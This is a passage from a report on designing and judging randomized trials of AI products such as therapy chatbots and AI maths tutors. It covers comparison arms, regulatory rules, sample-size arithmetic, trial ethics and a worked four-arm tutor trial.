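The amount of code is also an uncertain measure of the amount of work. The earlier Anthropic figure that Kwa discussed was an eightfold increase in the code that staff merge per day. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for the same predicted amount of work. If that also held at Anthropic, staff would be doing about 5.4 times as much work (8 ÷ 1.47). Some of that work would be tasks that nobody would have done without AI. Such tasks made up 47% of the estimated time for one person at METR, and removing the same share would leave 2.9 times as much of the work that engineers would have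 done anyway.

These corrections come from other people and other projects, so 2.9 is only an illustration, though it would still be a very large gain. To get an estimate, Anthropic could randomly assign some tasks to be done with older models or without AI. METR's recruiting difficulties suggest that working without AI would be unpopular.

### Conflicts of interest and the case for the vendors

Developers ran or helped run many of the studies in this field, including those of Therabot, Kai, Ash, ElliQ and Copilot. Random assignment limits how much a conflict of interest can distort a result, but a developer can still, without being dishonest, choose the comparison, the outcome, the length of the study and the number that goes in the headline.

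Companies also have good reasons not to start with a strong trial. The first study of a new chatbot has to establish whether people will use it and whether it is safe, and a comparison arm does little to answer either question. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind. Spring Health, the company where the researchers work, paid 125 people to try its chatbot for two weeks. Depression and anxiety each fell by 0.32 standard deviations.

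Graupensperger and colleagues rightly write that, without a comparison arm, such results are exploratory and not evidence of efficacy. Patients of the Swedish online clinic that Huhn and colleagues studied improved by slightly more, 0.38, before their treatment for depression began. Spring Health's users who started with worse symptoms also improved more, but regression to the mean produces that pattern even if the chatbot doesn't help them more.

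In the Ash study, automatic safeguards flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for a possible crisis, and clinicians agreed with all 76. The clinicians also read a random sample of 1,200 sessions and found no crisis that the safeguards had missed. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.25%, which would mean about 19 missed crises in the 7,417 sessions that were not flagged. The safeguards therefore caught at least about 80% of crises, and perhaps all of them.

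Trials with strong controls are also slow and expensive, because detecting small effects takes hundreds of people per arm and a good sham takes time to build and test. The product may have changed by the time the results come out, as Khanmigo had when Oreopoulos and Low published their two-year trial.

Some companies support research that could embarrass them. Khan Academy helped arrange the school district's participation in the Khanmigo trial and provided the data on what students typed. Foundations and public research councils funded the trial. Oreopoulos and Low found that students made little use of the tutor. They also cite a 2026 report in which Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students. According to that report, students often struggled to work out what to ask.

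Duolingo has responded to a mixed result too. *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation* (González-Fernández and de la Viña, 2025) compared Duolingo with classroom teaching. The app's users did better in general proficiency and in recognising vocabulary, but the classroom learners improved significantly more in listening. González-Fernández says in the University of Sheffield's *The power of language apps in a multilingual world* that Duolingo then invested significantly in its listening exercises, and the new features include video calls with its AI character. The classroom comparison was more useful to the company than a before-and-after test would have been, because learners can improve in all four skills and still be weaker in one than they would have been in a class.

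### What the rules require

Under the CONSORT 2025 checklist, researchers reporting a randomized trial should describe what the comparison arm received in enough detail for others to repeat it. They should also give the result for each arm, the difference between the arms with its margin of error, and any conflicts of interest. A report of the Therabot trial that follows the checklist has to include both arms' results, 7.93 and 4.22. Press releases and app store listings don't have to meet this standard.

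American federal law sorts evidence for educational programs into tiers, with well-run randomized trials at the top and correlational studies lower down. Grimaldi arranges Khan Academy's studies by tier, which makes it easy to see which are experiments. But the tiers rate how a study formed its groups, not what the comparison group received. One top-tier trial, with about 5,500 pupils in India, found a difference of 0.44 to 0.47 standard deviations between its two arms. Both arms had Khan Academy, and one also had a staff member in the computer lab who made sure pupils used it for about an hour a week. The trial is strong evidence for supervised practice, but it can't show how much a school gains by adopting Khan Academy without the supervisor.

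Schools that use federal funding for low-income pupils to improve weak schools need evidence from a sample of at least 300 pupils. Holt also points out that the rule does not specify what share of the pupils with access those 300 must be, so a vendor with 6,000 pupils could meet the requirement with the most active 5%.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. For health claims, it requires competent and reliable scientific evidence, which under its guidance generally means randomized controlled trials in humans. In 2016, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had made unfounded claims about memory and mental decline.

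The FTC judges an advertisement by what a reasonable customer would understand from it. By that standard, a claim of a "95% reduction in loneliness" should need evidence that loneliness fell by 95%, not just a survey in which 95% of people reported some improvement. A before-and-after claim such as "users' symptoms fell by half" is harder to judge, because it can be literally true but many customers will take it to mean that the product caused the fall.

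How the FDA treats a mental health app depends first on what the company says the app is for. The agency generally does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products that promote general wellness and make no claim to treat a disease. Slingshot tells users that its app Ash does not treat or diagnose disorders, and its slides urged the FDA to apply the existing wellness guidance to apps like Ash. A wellness app can therefore reach the market without a study that includes a comparison arm. Slingshot's own study nevertheless measured depression and anxiety with clinical questionnaires.

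A company that claims its product treats a psychiatric disorder must provide clinical data. The FDA's regulation for computerized behavioural therapy requires evidence that the therapy works as the device delivers it, but does not specify a comparison condition. The agency accepted a trial against usual treatment for one addiction app, but asked for a sham control for a later one, KIOS. Companies with similar products could therefore face different tests, and a company that calls its product a wellness app may face none.

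## Matching the comparison to the decision

Regulators leave much of the choice of comparison open, so anyone who pays for a trial needs a way to choose. A good start is to ask what people would do if the trial went against the product. A school that decides against an AI tutor will keep its present lessons, so it needs to compare the tutor with those. A developer who learns that the AI adds nothing to a program can sell the program without it, so the developer needs to compare the program with and without the AI.

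| Decision or claim | Comparison | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use or buy a product | Whatever its users would otherwise do | Which part of the product helps |
| Whether a particular mechanism works | A sham, or the same product without that part | Whether the whole product is worth having |
| Whether it can replace staff | Those staff, in a non-inferiority trial, ideally with an untreated arm too | Whether it helps people who have no access to staff |
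| Whether a first prototype is worth developing | A waiting list or no treatment | Whether something simpler would do as well |

### From question to comparison

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel on comparison conditions in trials of therapy, exercise programs and other behavioural treatments, because researchers and reviewers often disagreed about them. The panel's report, by Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, sets out a "pragmatic model", which amounts to five steps:

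1. Decide where the trial belongs in the product's development, from early testing to everyday use.
2. State its main purpose as one question that names the population, the product, the comparison, the outcome and the time period.
3. Choose the comparison that answers this question most clearly.
4. Look for barriers, such as ethical objections or a lack of money. Modify the comparison if that removes the barrier and keeps the question intact. Otherwise, reconsider the question.
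5. Acknowledge what the comparison can't show, and leave it to later trials if necessary.

Changing the comparison can change the question a trial answers without anyone noticing. Suppose a school district wants to know whether an AI tutor beats its remedial lessons. A reviewer objects that pupils with the tutor also get more individual attention, so the researchers replace the lessons with a friendly chatbot that teaches nothing. The trial can now show whether the tutor's teaching matters, but the district was never going to offer pupils that chatbot, and it still doesn't know whether to buy the tutor.

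Goldberg and colleagues advise starting with weak comparisons and moving to stronger ones. Freedland and colleagues explain that a very strong comparison early on can make researchers abandon something useful, while the bigger danger later is that clinics or schools adopt something useless because it beat a weak comparison.

A waiting list is therefore a reasonable first comparison for a prototype, but another weak comparison may be better. Freedland and colleagues cite two pooled analyses, one of depression trials and one of social anxiety trials, in which people improved more with no treatment than on a waiting list. These comparisons between trials are indirect, but they strengthen the suspicion that waiting holds people back. If volunteers will accept it, an arm with no promise of later treatment is safer.

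### The drug-trial guideline

Drug researchers have had international guidance on this since ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), also known as E10. ICH is the body through which regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common standards for drug trials. Its decision tree depends mainly on what treatment already exists:

- **No proven treatment exists.** Researchers can use a placebo, no treatment, different doses or another drug.
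- **A proven treatment saves lives or prevents irreversible harm.** Researchers should normally compare the new drug with that treatment, or add the new drug or a placebo to it.
- **A proven treatment exists for something less serious.** Researchers can still use a placebo. They can run a non-inferiority trial only if earlier trials of similar design reliably distinguished the proven treatment from a placebo.

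The last condition is a problem for therapy chatbots. ICH lists depression and anxiety among the disorders for which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials. If the same is true of therapy, a tie between a chatbot and a therapist would be weak evidence that the chatbot works unless the trial also had an untreated arm.

ICH also warns against giving the established treatment at too low a dose. If a new drug beats an underdosed treatment, the trial still shows that the drug works, provided that treatment does no harm, but it doesn't show that the drug is better than a proper dose of it. The same objection can be raised to the trial in which the Kai chatbot outperformed weekly therapy in groups of about 20 students.

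### Where the guidance disagrees

**How many arms.** ICH favours trials with several comparison arms, such as both a placebo and the proven treatment. Freedland and colleagues think that a three-arm trial can cause more problems than it solves, and that it is better to answer one question well than several poorly. They also call an untreated arm unnecessary when the purpose is to compare two treatments. That is reasonable if one treatment turns out better, but not if the researcher hopes to show that the two work equally well.

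**Whether to match time and attention.** In an editorial in a digital mental health journal, Birk and colleagues say that a meaningful comparison controls for attention, credibility and expectancy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the arms be identical except for access to AI, with the comparison arm getting a placeholder interface that has the same layout but the AI features disabled. It also allows ordinary practice as a control if researchers justify it.

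Freedland and colleagues do not think the conditions should always be matched. They imagine a trial of a six-session therapy against a ten-session one. The extra four sessions are part of the second therapy, so a trial that shortened it to six would test something no clinic offers. They prefer realistic comparisons unless the purpose is to isolate a mechanism.

For a buyer, Freedland and colleagues are right. If an AI tutor gets pupils to practise longer, the school benefits from the extra practice too, and a control that matched practice time would hide that benefit. But a trial without that control doesn't support a company's claim that its AI teaches well, because the gains may come from the extra practice.

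*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI, rather than the usual P < 0.05, because the field is young and false positives could set bad precedents. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that power and hypothesis tests make little sense for studies of how much AI improves people's abilities. It recommends describing in detail how people work with AI, since regulators and designers rarely face a simple yes-or-no choice.

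A school deciding whether to sign a contract for an AI tutor needs an estimate of the tutor's benefit, with a margin of error. A description of how students used it would still help the school understand why a tutor failed.

The 2026 guidelines are themselves untested. Nobody has yet shown that following all 33 of them improves research, as the work itself acknowledges.

### What a strong comparison costs

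The rule of 16 ÷ d² people per arm comes from the margin of error. With n people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing a two-sided 5% test, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

| Comparison | d | People per arm |
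|---|---|---|
| The therapy app ChatMind against questionnaires only | 0.47 | 72 |
| A typical effect on depression or anxiety in chatbot trials | 0.28 | 204 |
| The smallest effect that the Japanese trial of AI feedback was meant to detect | 0.10 | 1,600 |
| Khanmigo against usual remedial teaching, second year | 0.08 | 2,500 |

The stricter threshold of 0.005 raises the 16 to about 27, so every trial needs two-thirds more people.

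*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers with no better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4. That is optimistic when the comparison condition is strong. A trial built to detect an effect of 0.35 at the 0.005 threshold would need about 217 people per arm. If the AI's true contribution were 0.10, that trial would have only a 4% chance of detecting it.

By the logic of Freedland and colleagues' model, if a researcher can't run the strong comparison, it is better to change the question openly than to answer the original question with a weak comparison. For instance, the study could ask only whether the product is better than nothing.

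### Withholding help

ICH considers a placebo generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. In less serious cases, researchers can usually ask people to go without treatment, as long as nobody pressures them and they know what other treatments exist and how a delay could affect them. A waiting list may therefore be acceptable for people with mild anxiety, but not for people at risk of suicide.

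ICH describes several designs that keep a comparison arm but reduce the harm:

- **Add-on:** everyone gets the usual treatment, and only one arm gets the new product as well.
- **Early escape:** people who get worse leave for proper treatment, and the trial counts their leaving as an outcome.
- **Brief placebo period:** the placebo arm lasts only for the first part of the trial.
- **Randomized withdrawal:** everyone gets the product for a while, and then chance decides who loses it.

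Randomized withdrawal might suit AI tools that people already use, but it measures the effect of stopping, which can cause problems of its own, as ICH warns about drugs. A programmer who is out of practice, or a lonely person who loses a companion chatbot, might do worse than if they had never used the tool.

Freedland and colleagues point out that researchers also burden participants when they discourage the comparison arm from looking for help elsewhere, as in the ChatMind trial. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering the comparison arm the AI after the study. This is fair to participants, but if they know about the offer in advance, a no-treatment arm becomes a waiting list.

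### When the model changes before the trial ends

Like Khanmigo, some smartphone treatments for psychiatric conditions changed before their trials were published, according to a review cited in *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* (Lopez-Alcalde, Wieland and colleagues, 2024). Birk and colleagues say that research on AI models no longer in use is generally of historical interest.

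*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. That is the right choice for testing a mechanism, because researchers then know exactly what they tested. A buyer may prefer to let the vendor update the product as it would for any customer, and to record the date of each change. The result is then an average over several versions, which is closer to what a school would get. Either way, the comparison stays fair because both arms run over the same months.

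Evidence about mechanisms may stay useful longer than evidence about a single product. Birk and colleagues prefer studies of ingredients that work across many products. A district that runs a realistic trial of one AI tutor may get the answer it needs this year but have to check again in two years.

### A four-arm trial of an AI tutor

Suppose several school districts want to choose what pupils who are behind in maths should do in their existing remedial sessions. There are three 30-minute sessions a week for 30 weeks, or 45 hours per pupil. All four arms use these sessions, so none of them gets extra time:

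- **Usual practice:** whatever the school does now, including any software it already has.
- **Software without AI:** the vendor's lessons, exercises and worked solutions, with the tutor turned off.
- **AI tutor:** the same software with the tutor turned on, and only as much staff supervision as the schools would provide after buying it.
- **Human tutor:** one tutor per pupil, with the training that a district could afford to give every tutor.

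If the vendor can't turn the tutor off, the districts face what Freedland and colleagues call an insurmountable barrier. They should either drop that arm and the question it would answer, or use similar software without AI instead.

Staff record each pupil's last test score, attitude to maths and use of AI before anyone knows which arm the pupil will be in. A computer then assigns pupils at random within each school and grade, so every school has all four arms. Staff rotate between the two software rooms so that a good teacher doesn't give one room an advantage.

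| Difference | What it would tell the schools |
|---|---|
| AI tutor − usual practice | Whether to replace the present sessions with the whole package |
| Software without AI − usual practice | Whether the cheaper version is already an improvement |
| AI tutor − software without AI | Whether the AI is worth paying for |
| Human tutor − usual practice | What human tutoring is worth, and whether this trial can detect good teaching |
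| Human tutor − AI tutor | What pupils would lose if AI replaced their tutors |
| Human tutor − software without AI | What a tutor adds over independent practice |

For example, suppose pupils with the AI tutor gain 0.12 standard deviations more than pupils in usual practice. If pupils using the software without AI gain 0.11 more, the schools should buy the version without AI. If they gain only 0.03 more, the AI supplies most of the benefit. A two-arm trial comparing the AI tutor with usual practice would give 0.12 in both cases.

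**Size.** To detect a gain of 0.07, about what Khanmigo achieved, the rule of thumb requires 3,265 pupils per arm. Two adjustments change this:

- If last year's scores correlate at 0.8 with this year's, adjusting for them multiplies the number by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.
- If pupils work in groups of six and resemble their groupmates slightly (an intracluster correlation of 0.05), the number goes up by a factor of 1.25.

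The first three arms would each have about 1,500 pupils. The human-tutor arm could have 400, since each pupil takes up 45 hours of a tutor's time and the expected effect is larger, for a total of 4,900 pupils. The districts should name the main comparison, the AI tutor against usual practice, in advance.

With these numbers, the margin of error for the difference between the human tutor and the AI tutor is about 0.07 either way. If human tutors beat usual practice by 0.30, a reasonable non-inferiority margin would be half that, 0.15. The AI tutor would then pass only if its pupils came within about 0.08 of those with human tutors. If it failed, it could still be the best option for pupils who will never get a human tutor.

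A single school is too small to run this trial. With 120 pupils, 30 per arm, it could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.44 or larger, and allowing for the grouping of pupils would raise that threshold. It would learn more by relying on the districts' results and checking whether its own pupils use the product at all.

**Tests without the tool.** The main outcome is the score on the districts' end-of-year standardized maths test, which every pupil takes without the software, a chatbot or a tutor. A second test after the summer would show whether the gains last. The vendor shouldn't write either test. Researchers can also record how well pupils solve practice problems with the tool, but they should report this separately, because practice results can differ widely from test results, as the Turkish trial of ChatGPT-like tutors showed. To check for harm, they should ask pupils in all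 four arms the same questions about confidence, dependence on help and dislike of maths.

**AI use in every arm.** Pupils and teachers will use AI whatever arm they are in:

| Arm | What to record |
|---|---|
| Usual practice | AI features in the school's present software, worksheets that teachers write with AI, pupils' own chatbots |
| Software without AI | Chatbots that pupils open during sessions or use at home |
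| AI tutor | Messages to the tutor, minutes of active use, software versions, other chatbots |
| Human tutor | AI that tutors use to prepare or teach, pupils' own chatbots |

The schools shouldn't forbid AI outside the sessions, because pupils will have it after the purchase too. Logs can record AI use during the sessions, but measuring its use for homework requires a survey. Pupils may hide chatbot use from a teacher, so the survey could be anonymous and identify only the pupil's arm. That is enough to estimate the share of pupils using AI in each arm, which are *p* and *q* in the contamination formula.

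Other kinds of outside help, such as a private tutor, matter too. In *Usual and unusual care*, Freedland, Mohr and colleagues say that care outside the study has important but under-recognised effects on behavioural trials.

Researchers often describe the usual-practice arm poorly. Dawson, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials*, reviewed 83 protocols and found that the amount of detail varied greatly. The districts should let lessons vary between schools and have someone visit a sample of them each term. Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024), in *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, warn that standardizing usual care can make a trial less applicable to the outside world. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations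 for stroke research, advises reporting both the planned comparison and what the comparison group actually received. If half the schools add an AI feature to their ordinary maths software in January, the trial report needs to include it.
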